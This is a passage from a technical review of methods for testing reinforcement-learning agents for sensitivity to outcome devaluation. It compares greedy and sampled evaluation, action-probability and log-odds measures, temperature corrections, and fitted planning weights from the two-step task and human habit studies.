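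Churn doesn't occur during a test with frozen weights, but the experimenter must still choose which saved copy, or checkpoint, to test. In some states, the checkpoint from one update earlier would give the opposite result. The 10% figure is an average over states, not the chance that the agent's choice about a particular lever will change. An algorithm that widened the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions reduced churn substantially, so a small gap probably makes a reversal more likely. The planning agent's ranking should therefore be less stable after devaluation, when its two values are close together, than at baseline.

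Testing several checkpoints would reveal this instability. If pressing ranked first in 12 of 20 neighbouring checkpoints, greedy evaluation of any single checkpoint would show 0% or 100% pressing, but the full set would suggest a near tie. The 20 checkpoints would still count as one agent. If the experimenter devalues the outcome through further training, some greedy actions would change even if the outcome kept its value, so the test also needs a comparison copy of the agent that gets the same number of updates with the outcome still valuable.

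Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, later found churn in PPO, TD3 and soft actor-critic, which all train a separate policy network. In a variant of DQN, they found that changes in the greedy action accumulated over successive updates. Penalizing changes in the network's outputs on data outside the current training batch reduced churn and often improved scores.

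Schaul and colleagues found that churn could be useful because it made agents try different actions. DQN-type agents often still learned well when ε was set to zero after the first 2% of training, but performance collapsed in most games when the agents also acted from a copy of the network that rarely changed. This is compatible with Tang and Berseth's result, since they reduced churn without eliminating it.

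Churn can affect a whole route. In *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026), a PPO agent in a grid of four rooms had learned by round 60 of 195 to avoid a room on the optimal route. The paper attributes this to value churn. If the lever were in that room, an experimenter testing the agent at that stage could mistake a navigation error for sensitivity to devaluation.

Separate training runs can differ even more than neighbouring checkpoints. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) used the same method to train three agents to make a simulated cheetah run. One started with a small hop, another with a walk, and the third with a medium-sized hop followed by a larger jump. They also proved that for two softmax policies at the same temperature, the KL divergence is at most twice the largest difference between their action values, divided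 by the temperature. Greedy policies have no such limit. If two agents have value gaps of 0.01 and −0.01, the first always presses and the second never does under greedy evaluation, but they press 50.5% and 49.5% of the time when sampled at τ = 0.5.

### Forty agents on eight Atari games

The most direct comparison of the two modes measures game scores and not devaluation. Jang, Yang and Choi (2025), in *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds*, trained 40 PPO agents, five on each of eight Atari games, for ten million steps each. They then tested every agent with eleven selection rules, for 100 episodes per rule. The rules included greedy choice, softmax at five temperatures, and rules that removed the lowest-ranked actions or flattened the probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the trained policy unchanged. These are the mean scores for greedy choice and three of the temperatures:

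| Game | Greedy | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,008 | 984 | 1,106 | 1,056 |
| Boxing | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| Breakout | 154 | 198 | 242 | 205 |
| Enduro | 775 | 787 | 780 | 678 |
| Freeway | 21.4 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 22.0 |
| KungFuMaster | 22,803 | 31,318 | 19,290 | 13,740 |
| Pong | 21.00 | 20.99 | 20.95 | 20.84 |
| Qbert | 3,894 | 3,778 | 3,440 | 2,405 |

Greedy choice scored higher than the trained policy in five games and lower in three. It had the highest score of all eleven rules in three games (Boxing, Pong and Qbert), but that count understates how well it did, because it was compared with ten alternatives and some of the differences were tiny. Sampling at 0.5 beat greedy choice by 57% in Breakout, while greedy choice beat the trained policy by 62% in Qbert.

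Jang and colleagues report that variation in Pong scores, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 0.00 under greedy choice and 0.03 under sampling from the trained policy. It rose to 2.90 under a rule that removed the two lowest-ranked actions and flattened the probabilities of the rest. The mean score under that rule was only 2.80, on a scale from −21 to 21, so the standard deviation was about 8, and dividing it by a mean near zero inflated the result.

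They attribute poor scores under heavy sampling to PPO's value network being too optimistic about unlikely actions. As evidence, they report that such actions turned out worse than the network had predicted. But this network predicts the average result of the policy's choices, so a below-average action will fall short of even a perfect prediction. In the press-or-wait task, an agent that presses 86% of the time earns an average of 0.77, while each wait earns 0. PPO also chooses actions with its policy network, so errors in the value network can't directly lower the score of a frozen agent.

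These scores show that switching between greedy and sampled evaluation can change performance greatly, even when the task and the trained network stay the same. If an agent must play well to reach the lever, the mode will also affect how often the agent can press it. The scores don't show which mode detects devaluation better, because each score combines the results of many choices and no outcome was devalued.

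### Loops and hidden state

Jang and colleagues suggest that a little randomness helped some agents escape repetitive loops, though they didn't test this. An agent without memory can get stuck in a loop when two situations look the same to it, because under greedy selection it takes the same action in both, even if they require different ones.

Suppose the lever is in the middle of a three-cell corridor and the agent starts at either end with equal probability. The agent should move right from the left end and left from the right end, but the two ends look identical to it. A policy that picks a direction at random needs two moves on average and reaches the lever within ten moves on 99.9% of trials. If training leaves the agent with a 51% probability of moving right, its greedy version always moves right. It reaches the lever from the left end, but from the right end it runs into the wall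 forever.

Under greedy evaluation, the agent would then reach the lever on only half of the trials before devaluation, so the measured effect could not exceed 50 points. Greedy evaluation can also overstate the effect. If the devaluation phase dimmed the lights and made two previously distinct ends look alike, a greedy agent could reach the lever half as often with its values unchanged, which would look like sensitivity to devaluation. Recording where the agent stops, as well as whether it presses, would reveal the problem.

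Limited training can have the same effect as hidden state. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) had a DQN agent name the item of clothing in an image, guessing again after each mistake. On new images, the agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer at every step. Two other versions, one that guessed randomly after a first mistake and one that tried the labels in order of probability, did better on new images, although all three did equally well in training.

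Ghosh and colleagues also showed that an agent that can't remember its earlier guesses does best by choosing each label with probability proportional to the square root of the chance that the label is correct. With two labels whose chances are 80% and 20%, the agent should guess the first label two-thirds of the time, which takes 1.8 guesses on average. A greedy agent without memory always guesses the first label, so it never finds the answer in the 20% of cases where the second is correct. An agent that remembers its mistakes needs only 1.2 guesses on average. But they also prove that adding randomness through a general method such as an entropy bonus can fail badly, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation. Raising the temperature everywhere therefore doesn't reliably fix loops.

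Some planning programs avoid loops without randomness. In *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, one version of the greedy policy tracks the states it has visited and moves only to new ones. This rule would invalidate a press-or-wait test, because waiting leaves the agent in the same state. The rule would therefore forbid waiting and could force a planning agent to press.

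### Repeated episodes and sticky actions

In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, a greedy agent with frozen weights does the same thing in every episode. A hundred episodes then give no more information than one, and their standard error is zero only because they are identical. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) therefore runs a single greedy episode in its deterministic grid worlds but averages 256 in FrozenLake, where the environment is random.

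The original Atari emulator used in this research is almost entirely deterministic. Machado and colleagues showed how much this matters with an algorithm they call the Brute, which searches for a good sequence of actions and repeats it. In the game Asterix, the Brute scored 6,909 and DQN scored 3,501. They then added sticky actions, where the emulator repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 at each step instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's score fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123.

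Other ways of varying the episodes have drawbacks. Starting each game with a random number of idle steps leaves the rest of the game deterministic, and in Freeway it has no effect. Replacing some actions with random ones works like epsilon-greedy selection, so it brings back the noise floor that greedy evaluation was supposed to remove.

Sticky actions don't create this floor if the agent always makes the same choice. A planning agent that always waits after devaluation never presses in any of the 100 episodes, because the emulator can only repeat its waiting. Sticky actions then add no information about the agent's preference. They help when they take the agent into different states, where it may rank the actions differently.

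Sticky actions can cause false presses if the agent moves between levers. Suppose it presses a valued lever and then, on the next step, chooses to wait at a devalued one. The emulator repeats the press 25% of the time, so an experimenter who counts executed actions would record residual responding that the agent didn't choose. The experimenter should count the actions the agent selects, before the emulator changes them.

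Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, built a fuller testing procedure around sticky actions. It makes all 18 joystick actions available in every game and keeps the same starting state while varying the random seed. It also ends an episode after five minutes without reward, because a bug in the emulator could leave agents stuck indefinitely. A devaluation test should not copy this last rule. The test removes reward deliberately, so the rule could end it before the experimenter has enough choices, and a fixed number of steps is safer.

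Jang and colleagues don't state whether they used sticky actions. If their games were fully deterministic, each agent's 100 greedy episodes would be identical, and the greedy score for each game would be based on five distinct results, one per agent.

### The mean action in continuous control

Some agents choose a quantity, such as how hard to push a lever, instead of picking from a list. Their policy is often a Gaussian distribution, and "deterministic" evaluation usually takes its mean. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024) say in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* that it is common to train with noise and switch it off for deployment. They treat the return with noise and the return without it as two separate objectives. Reducing the noise in training brings the two objectives closer together, but too little can slow learning or leave the agent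 stuck with a poor policy.

Suppose a push counts as a press if its force exceeds 1, and the force of the agent's pushes has a standard deviation of 0.5. If devaluation lowers the mean force from 2.0 to 1.1, an agent that takes its mean action still presses every time, while the press rate with sampled actions falls from 98% to 58%. If the mean falls to 0.9, the agent never presses when it takes its mean action, but the sampled rate is still 42%. Reporting the mean force avoids this threshold and shows how much the agent's behaviour has changed.

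The mean can also be an action that the agent would rarely take and earns little reward. Hussing and colleagues use a toy task where reward peaks at actions −2 and 2. If a policy chose actions near each peak equally often, its mean would be 0, where the reward is only about 4% of its peak value. A single Gaussian can't represent two separate peaks, but more flexible policies can, and for them the mean is a poor substitute for the most probable action.

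### Running both tests

Greedy evaluation tests whether pressing still ranks first, while sampled evaluation measures how often the agent would press if it acted on its policy. For an agent trained with PPO or soft actor-critic, the two methods test different policies. Keshari points out that these policies coincide only when the trained policy gives nearly all its probability to one action.

Once the agent is trained, running both greedy and sampled evaluations takes little compute. Keshari tested every final checkpoint under both rules on the same game levels, and also measured the score of an agent that chose uniformly at random among the 15 available actions. Using the same checkpoint and starting states for both tests ensures that any difference in the results comes from the selection rule and not from the network or the task. Keshari also recommends checking the rule in the code, because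 a program labeled deterministic can still sample at every step.

If sampled pressing falls but the greedy agent still presses, the value gap may have shrunk or the policy may have become noisier. If greedy pressing stops but the sampled rate hardly changes, the actions are probably nearly tied, and the experimenter should check neighbouring checkpoints. A reversal that appears in both tests and persists across checkpoints is much stronger evidence, because extra noise that affects all actions equally can't reverse a preference.

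If neither test shows a change, that is weaker evidence of insensitivity than it seems, because at a very low temperature both tests would miss the 40% planning agent's sensitivity. Jang and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature to get good and stable scores. In a devaluation test, however, the temperature changes the size of the effect, so the experimenter should fix it before seeing the results.

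## Reporting action probabilities instead of choices

An experimenter can see only whether a rat presses, so they have to estimate the probability of a press by counting. Many artificial agents calculate that probability before every choice, and the experimenter can read it from the program. If the weights and the input stay fixed, this reading has no sampling error, whereas a comparison of 20 choices before devaluation with 20 after has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The experimenter can also detect a change too small to alter which action is most probable.

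Very small probabilities are just as easy to read. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) lists the probabilities of a chess network's candidate moves layer by layer. One move had a probability of 0.04% in layer 7 and 4.76% in the final output. An experimenter would need about 250,000 choices to estimate a probability of 0.04% by counting, with a standard error of a tenth of its value.

Action probabilities can also be computed for places the agent wouldn't go, where its choices can't be observed. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent trained with PPO to find cheese in mazes. They ran its network once for every open square of a maze and got the probabilities of all five actions (four moves and doing nothing) at each square.

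If an agent's planning involves chance, an experimenter has to average readings from the network over many plans. The simulated robot that Han and colleagues tested draws its goal image at random from memory and plans with an evolutionary strategy, a search method that tries random variations. Han and colleagues counted exits instead of averaging readings, pooling two trials from each of 50 robots into 100 observations. Their chi-square test treats these observations as independent, although two trials by the same robot probably resemble each other.

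### Four measures of the change

With readings from before and after devaluation, an experimenter can compare press probabilities, log-odds, whole policies or the action values themselves. These are calculated results for agents from the press-or-wait task:

| Agent | Fall in press probability (points) | Fall in log-odds | KL divergence, before to after | Fall in value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
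| Planning, τ = 0.5 | 41 | 2 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Planning, τ = 1 | 24 | 1 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 40% planning, τ = 0.5 | 13 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| 40% planning, τ = 0.05 | 0.005 | 8 | 0.00005 | 0.4 |
| Cached, τ raised from 0.25 to 1 | 26 | 2.7 | 0.24 | 0 |

Only the value gap ranks the agents by how much devaluation changed their values. The other measures mix that change with the temperature.

The fall in probability is the easiest to interpret, because it shows how much less often the agent would press in that state. But it depends heavily on the starting probability. Adding 2 to an action's logit (the raw score that the network converts into a probability) can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses the same problem in experiments that replace part of a network's internal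 activity and measure how the output changes.

A probability near zero also can't fall much further. In one experiment in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the correct answer started with an average probability of 0.03, so no intervention could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. The probability measure missed a component that worked against the correct answer, while the difference between logits detected it. A devaluation test has the same problem if the agent rarely pressed before devaluation.

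Log-odds have no lower limit. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) altered a network's internal activity on one square of the board and found that the log-odds of the best move fell by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. The same fall from 99.9% would leave the probability at 99.3%. Counting only reversed preferences would miss many such changes. In a task described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a language model's log-odds for the correct name over the wrong one were 3.5, or about 33 to 1. A fall to 0.5 would cut the odds to 1.6 to 1, but the correct name would still be more likely.

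Noise can still change the log-odds, though. In the table, raising the cached agent's temperature lowers its log-odds by 2.7, more than devaluation lowers those of either planning agent. With more than two actions, the log-odds of pressing against waiting can also fall because waiting became more attractive, so the experimenter should report both probabilities.

A divergence compares whole policies, which is useful when nobody knows in advance what the agent will do instead of pressing. Schaul and colleagues use the total variation distance, the amount of probability that moves between actions:

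½ Σ |π_before(a) − π_after(a)|

With two actions, this equals the size of the change in press probability. The KL divergence gives more weight to actions that become much rarer, and its value depends on which distribution comes first. For the planning agent at τ = 0.5, it is 0.36 from before to after devaluation and 0.45 in reverse.

Neither divergence shows whether pressing rose or fell, so an agent that pressed more after devaluation could score the same as one that pressed less. Both also include changes in the probabilities of other actions. If an agent presses 20% of the time throughout, but the probabilities of two other actions change from 70% and 10% to 10% and 70%, the total variation is 0.6 and the devaluation effect is zero.

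### Correcting log-odds for temperature

Softmax log-odds are the value gap divided by the temperature, so multiplying them by the temperature recovers the gap. At τ = 0.5, devaluation lowers the planning agent's log-odds by 2, from 1.8 to −0.2. At τ = 1, it lowers them by 1, from 0.9 to −0.1. Multiplying either drop by its temperature gives 1, the value the outcome lost.

If the temperature differs between baseline and test, the experimenter has to multiply each log-odds by its own temperature before subtracting. The cached agent's log-odds are 3.6 at τ = 0.25 and 0.9 at τ = 1. Both correspond to a value gap of 0.9, so the apparent 26-point effect disappears.

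The correction also shows the partial sensitivity that a low temperature hides. At τ = 0.05, the 40% planning agent's log-odds fall from 18 to 10, which gives the correct change of 0.4 in its value gap. The experimenter should calculate log-odds from the logits, not from the probabilities. At log-odds of 18, the probability is so close to 1 that the 32-bit numbers many programs use round it to exactly 1, and the log-odds calculated from it are infinite.

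Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive a more general formula that also covers agents penalised for departing from a reference policy. With two actions and a penalty weight of λ, it gives:

value gap = λ × (log-odds of pressing − reference log-odds)

The agent described earlier has a reference policy that presses 90% of the time, and its λ is 0.5. After devaluation, its log-odds of pressing fall from about 4 to 2, and multiplying this drop by λ gives the correct change of 1 in the value gap. But if the experimenter ignored the reference when calculating the gap after devaluation, the result would be 1.0 instead of −0.1. An experimenter who doesn't know the reference policy can therefore still calculate the change in the value gap, as long as the reference stays the same, but can't calculate the gap at any one time.

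Schulman and colleagues' formula applies to the best policy for the agent's current values, and a partly trained network may be far from that policy. The values are also soft values, which include the bonuses the agent can expect for varied behaviour. In the lever room described earlier, the corrected log-odds after devaluation show a value gap of 0.30 in favour of entering, all of it from the bonus for varied behaviour inside the room.

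### Why epsilon-greedy probabilities are not enough

Epsilon-greedy probabilities depend on which action has the higher estimated value, but not on how much higher it is. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent presses 95% of the time when pressing has the higher value and 5% of the time when it has the lower, so the log-odds of pressing are about 2.9 or −2.9. If devaluation makes pressing the lower-valued action, the log-odds fall by about 5.9, whether the gap between the two values went from 0.9 to −0.1 or from 0.02 to −0.02. If the gap only shrinks from 0.9 to 0.5, the log-odds don't change.

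Changing ε also changes the measured effect. At ε = 0.01, the same reversal lowers the log-odds by 10.6, even though the agent has learned nothing different. An experimenter should therefore record the action values themselves.

Some agents combine epsilon with softmax, and for these the experimenter can remove the uniform part first:

P = (P′ − ε/K) / (1 − ε)

P′ is the probability the agent acts on, and P is the softmax probability. With ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.5, skipping this step would make the planning agent's value gap appear to fall by 0.86 instead of 1.

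Schulman and colleagues note that the values Q-learning estimates are very inaccurate in practice. This matters less in a devaluation test, which measures what the agent has learned rather than the true value of pressing. But an error that changes between the two readings would look like an effect of devaluation.

### Preferences that are not values

The logits of a PPO policy network are preferences, which need not equal action values divided by a temperature. According to the textbook chapter *Policy Gradient Methods*, preferences don't settle at specific numbers. If the best policy always takes the same action, training keeps raising that action's preference without limit.

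In a simplified calculation for the press-or-wait task, with plain policy-gradient updates and no entropy bonus, each update raises the log-odds of pressing in proportion to P(press) × P(wait). The updates shrink as the agent becomes more certain but never reach zero. Starting from 50%, the agent needs about 6.6 times as much training to reach log-odds of 6 (99.8%) as to reach 4 (98.2%), although pressing is worth 0.9 throughout.

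This matters for comparisons of brief and long training. If devaluation lowered the log-odds by 2 in both agents, pressing would fall by about 10 percentage points in the briefly trained agent and 1.6 percentage points in the long-trained one. The long-trained agent would look more habitual when measured by probability but equally sensitive when measured by log-odds. No temperature would convert either result into a change in value.

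With an entropy bonus, the optimal log-odds are finite, but training may end while the policy is still far from them. If the true value gap is 0.9 and the bonus has weight α = 0.01, the optimal log-odds are 90. If training ended at log-odds of 6, multiplying by α would give a value gap of only 0.06.

PPO's value network doesn't provide action values either, because it estimates the value of a state, not of each action. An experimenter could make the agent press from a saved state and average the rewards that follow, but this would measure what pressing earns in the environment, not a value the agent has learned. For PPO agents, it is safer to report the uncorrected change in log-odds as a change in preference.

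### Large changes in tiny probabilities

If the probability of a press rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the log-odds rise by 4.6. The same increase would raise a probability of 9% to 91%. In a test of 1,000 choices, the expected number of presses would rise only from 0.001 to 0.1, so the agent would most likely never press in either case.

The difference can still matter over a long run. In 10,000 choices, the chance of at least one press is about 1% at the lower probability and 63% at the higher one. The importance of this difference depends on what a single press does. Reporting the probabilities alongside the log-odds lets readers judge whether it matters.

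### Which states to probe

The most informative states are usually those where the agent must choose between the outcome and something else. Mini and colleagues call these decision squares. Their agent had trained with the cheese always near the top-right corner, and the decision square was where the path to the cheese split from the path to the corner. To test an edit that weakened the agent's pursuit of cheese, they compared the probability of the first move towards the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes before and after the edit.

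Action probabilities from one such state aren't enough to show which goal an agent prefers. Across about 5,000 mazes, three distances, including the one from the decision square to the cheese, predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The agent's preference depended on the layout, so testing it in a single maze could have suggested either goal.

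The experimenter should average action probabilities over the same states, with the same weights, before and after devaluation. Suppose an agent presses 90% of the time in one state and 20% in another, and devaluation changes neither rate. If the first state's share of visits falls from 80% to 20%, and the second state accounts for the rest, the average over visited states drops from 76% to 34%. Schaul and colleagues mention several ways to weight states, including equally, by how often they came up in training, and by how often a fixed policy visits them.

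Some probe states should be ones the agent would no longer visit after devaluation. In the earlier example, a planning agent with ε = 0.1 entered the lever room on 95% of trials and pressed on 5% of its visits, or 4.75% of all trials. An agent that avoids the room, entering on only 5% of trials, but still ranks pressing first once inside would press on 95% of its visits, which is also 4.75% of all trials. The two press counts would match, but probing both agents in the lever room would give a press probability of 5% for the planning agent and 95% for the other.

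Action probabilities measured in states the agent no longer visits may be out of date. If the agent kept learning after devaluation, it may have updated its values only along its new route, leaving its old preference at the lever uncorrected. That preference could still matter if something returned the agent to the lever. Probabilities measured in states the agent could never have reached are less useful, because the network's outputs there may have little to do with the agent's values.

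Each probe must include the agent's memory state, if it has one, and whatever tells the agent about the devaluation. A recording from before devaluation that still shows the outcome as valuable would make a sensitive agent look insensitive.

### From single choices to outcomes

Action probabilities at individual states don't directly show how often an agent reaches an outcome many steps away. Suppose the lever is 20 moves away and one wrong move ends the attempt. If devaluation lowers the probability of each correct move from 99% to 95%, the agent's chance of reaching the lever falls from 82% to 36%.

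The effect nearly disappears if the agent can recover from wrong moves. When a wrong move only takes it back one step, an agent that moves correctly 95% of the time still reaches the lever, in about 22 moves on average. The reported action probabilities are the same in both environments.

Choosing the apparently correct action more often can even make the agent slower. *Policy Gradient Methods* describes a corridor of three cells that look identical to the agent, with the goal beyond the right-hand end. In the middle cell the controls are reversed, so "right" moves the agent left. The agent does best when it chooses "right" 59% of the time, reaching the goal in about 12 steps. If it chooses "right" 95% of the time, it needs more than 44 steps.

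Mini and colleagues summarised routes with a normalised path probability, the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to a square. This makes near and distant squares comparable, because a constant 95% per step gives 0.95 for any length, but it does not measure how often the agent reaches the square. When they steered the agent by editing its network, the average across maze squares was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with eleven. If those were the probabilities at every step of a ten-step path, the agent's chance of following it without a mistake would double, from 1.3% to 2.6%.

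Measuring how often the agent reaches the outcome therefore still requires rollouts, which are complete episodes in which the agent acts and the environment responds. Rollouts reintroduce sampling error, but with 1,000 of them the standard error of a rate is at most 1.6 percentage points. In a small environment with known rules, the experimenter can avoid this error by calculating the probability of every state at every step.

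### What to report

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, since each costs little once the network has run. Schulz and Scheuber ask researchers who use language models to publish the number of runs, the temperature and the model versions. A report on a devaluation test of an artificial agent should contain:

- the selection rule and its settings (ε, τ, and any entropy or KL coefficient) in training, at baseline and in the test
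- the size of the rewards
- how the experimenter devalued the outcome, and whether weights and memory stayed fixed during the test
- the probe states, how the experimenter chose them and how much weight each one has
- the probability of the trained action at those states before and after devaluation, with the logits or action values beneath it
- the entropy of the policy at the same states, before and after
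- the choices counted in rollouts, both greedy and sampled, with the number of opportunities
- how often the agent reached the outcome, if that takes more than one step
- the number of separately trained agents, and the result for each one

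## Separating randomness from habit with controls and fitted models

A single press rate can't show how much residual responding comes from random choice and how much from habit. Suppose an agent gives planned values a weight of w and cached values a weight of 1 − w. After devaluation, the planned value gap is −0.1 and the cached one is still 0.9, so the combined gap is 0.9 − w. Under softmax selection with inverse temperature β:

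log-odds of pressing after devaluation = β(0.9 − w)

A press rate of 45% corresponds to log-odds of −0.2. A pure planner with noisy choices (w = 1, β = 2) produces this rate, but so does a much less noisy agent that relies partly on habit (w = 0.92, β = 10). Because both agents press at the same rate after devaluation, they can't be distinguished by their choices in that phase, however many are recorded.

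The problem is worse if the agent still prefers pressing. A press rate of 73% fits w = 0 with β = 1.1, w = 0.4 with β = 2, and w = 0.8 with β = 10, so the agent could be relying entirely on cached values or mostly on planning.

### Using the choices before devaluation

Before devaluation, the planned and cached gaps are both 0.9, so the log-odds of pressing are 0.9β for any w. The noisy planner has log-odds of 1.8 and presses 86% of the time, while the less noisy agent has log-odds of 9 and presses 99.99% of the time. Thirty choices are usually enough to distinguish them, because the noisy planner would press on all 30 only about 1% of the time.

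Dividing one set of log-odds by the other removes β and gives the planning weight:

w = 0.9 × (1 − log-odds after / log-odds before)

This works only if β stays the same in both phases. If β falls from 4 to 1 in a cached agent, its log-odds fall from 3.6 to 0.9, and the formula gives w = 0.68. The agent would appear to plan about two-thirds of the time, although it doesn't plan at all.

A baseline near 100% also makes β hard to estimate by counting presses. An agent with β = 5 presses 98.9% of the time, so it has about a one in three chance of pressing on all 100 baseline choices. An agent with β = 10 would almost always do so. If the press rate after devaluation is 73%, w is 0.7 if β is 5 and 0.8 if β is 10. Reading the log-odds from the program avoids this problem.

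Some researchers replace w and β with two separate weights, one for planned values and one for cached values, as in *Spontaneous mind wandering impairs model-based decision making*. In the press-or-wait task, these weights are βw and β(1 − w), respectively. They are 2 and 0 for the noisy planner, and 9.2 and 0.8 for the less noisy agent. Devaluation lowers the planned gap by 1 and does not change the cached gap, so the fall in log-odds equals the planning weight. The less noisy agent therefore has the larger fall, even though only that agent has a habit.

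### Evidence from the two-step task

Psychologists usually estimate w from the two-step task, a gambling task that Kool and colleagues simulated. The player first chooses A or B. A leads to state a on 70% of trials and to state b on the rest, while B does the reverse. The player then makes a second choice, which may win money, and the chances of winning drift over time.

Suppose the player chooses A, lands in b by a rare transition and wins. A cached agent becomes more likely to choose A again, because a reward followed it. A planning agent becomes more likely to choose B, which usually leads to b. Without rare transitions, both agents would repeat A.

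Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, explain that this need for randomness leaves subjects little to gain from the effort of planning. In the original task, simulated planning and cached agents both won on about 56% of trials, compared with 50% for random choice. In a simplified version with more predictable transitions and rewards, the planner won on 65% of trials and the cached agent on 59%. The useful randomness is in the environment, where the experimenter can see each rare transition, whereas randomness in the agent's own choices can create false evidence of planning.

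In the simplified version of the two-step task, a softmax agent sometimes chooses the action it values less, and that action is more often the wrong one. After a wrong choice, a reward is more likely to come through a rare transition, and the agent is more likely to switch on the next trial because its values already favoured the other action. A purely cached agent therefore repeated its choice less often after rewarded rare transitions than after rewarded common ones, which researchers usually take as a sign of planning. This false sign disappeared when Akam and colleagues added a term to the analysis for whether each choice had been correct.

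Other cached strategies are harder to detect. One agent used the place where it had last won as a cue, learning rules such as "after a win in a, choose A". Another estimated which state currently gave more reward and responded to each possibility with a fixed action. Neither predicted where its actions would lead, but both looked like planners in the standard analysis. A devaluation test should distinguish them from planners, because neither uses the outcome's current value.

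The planning weight, w, also depends on the task. Kool and colleagues note that the original task can measure the balance between planning and cached values even though planning earns no extra reward. When they designed a version in which planning did earn more, people planned more. A low w in the original task may therefore show only that planning wasn't worthwhile. *Reinforcement Learning With Parsimonious Computation and a Forgetting Process* adds that w may reflect either how well someone has learned the transitions or how much they use that knowledge.

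### How well a fitted model recovers w

To find out whether a model can measure w, researchers simulate agents with known settings, fit the model to their choices, and compare the estimates with the true values. Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates*, did this for the two-step task. These are the correlations they found between true and recovered values:

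| Trials | β at first choice, from choices | w, from choices | w, from choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5,000 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Of 31 earlier studies that used the original task, 25 had 201 trials or fewer, too few to estimate w well from choices alone. Shahar and colleagues also analysed data from 554 young people who took the task twice, about a year and a half apart. Estimates of w from the two sessions correlated at only 0.16, or 0.21 when the fit also used information from the whole group. Some participants' reliance on planning may have changed between sessions, since they were between 14 and 24 at the first.

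Reaction times help recover w because people choose faster when the values are further apart. A standard policy network does the same amount of computation for every choice, so its timing doesn't depend on the values. But an artificial agent can easily make 5,000 choices, which is enough to recover w well from choices alone.

More choices help much less when the agent chooses almost at random. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, tested a model of a different learning task, with two learning rates and an inverse temperature, β. They recovered all three parameters well unless β was very low. Their model has no planning weight, w, but w is also hard to recover when β is very low. At β = 0.2, a cached agent presses 54.5% of the time after devaluation and a planning agent 49.5%. An experimenter would need about 1,600 choices from each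 agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with about 20 at β = 2.

In people, β may also change between phases. Pulcu and Browning estimated it separately for each block of their task and found that people chose more randomly when the outcomes were noisier. Hiding the outcomes in a devaluation test could affect choice similarly, so researchers shouldn't assume β stays constant.

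### From the two-step task to a devaluation test

*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* tested directly whether signs of planning in the two-step task predict sensitivity to devaluation. In its first experiment, 90 people played two simplified versions side by side, one for gold coins and one for silver. After 200 trials, they read that the container for one colour was full, so further coins of that colour were worthless. They then had ten trials for each colour without seeing the results, and each choice still cost one cent.

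The sensitivity score was the number of responses for the valued coin minus the number for the devalued one. People whose planning index was one standard deviation higher scored 1.26 points higher on average. The fitted w also predicted sensitivity, though its 95% interval only just excluded zero. In a second experiment, 95 people chose between an action that usually led to gold and one that usually led to silver, and planning again predicted sensitivity. The index of cached learning didn't predict sensitivity in either experiment.

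Noise could produce a similar correlation, because someone who chooses at random shows few signs of planning and only a weak preference for the valued coin. But noise should also weaken the signs of cached learning, and these were unrelated to sensitivity to devaluation. This doesn't rule noise out completely, because people who plan more may rely less on cached values, which would offset the effect of noise.

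The scores in the first experiment are another reason to doubt that noise was the main cause. They clustered at 0 and 10, so many people either treated the two coins alike or responded only for the valued one. A noisy planner who responded 86% of the time for the valued coin and 45% for the devalued one would instead score about 4.

Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, compared six tasks meant to measure habits, including two devaluation tasks and a two-step task, and found no evidence that the tasks measured the same thing. Their findings conflict less with the coin experiments than they seem to, because their two-step measure was cached learning, which hadn't predicted sensitivity to devaluation in the coin experiments either. The 2024 results are still a good reason not to use a two-step estimate as a substitute for a devaluation test.

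### Habits that grow through repetition

A fitted w can miss habit altogether if habits don't depend on stored values. *Habits without values* (2019) proposes a model in which taking an action strengthens it, whatever the outcome. Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of rule. For the action the agent has just taken, habit strength H changes as follows:

H ← H + η(1 − H)

Here η is the learning rate for habits. The strengths of actions not taken fall towards zero. With η = 0.04, an agent that always presses reaches a habit strength of 0.80 after 40 presses and almost 1 after 240.

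*Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* traces the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, whose "law of exercise" stated that people tend to repeat earlier actions regardless of reward. Nebe and colleagues found support for the law in experiments that varied how often people made a choice independently of its value. Choices people made more often in training became more habitual in the test.

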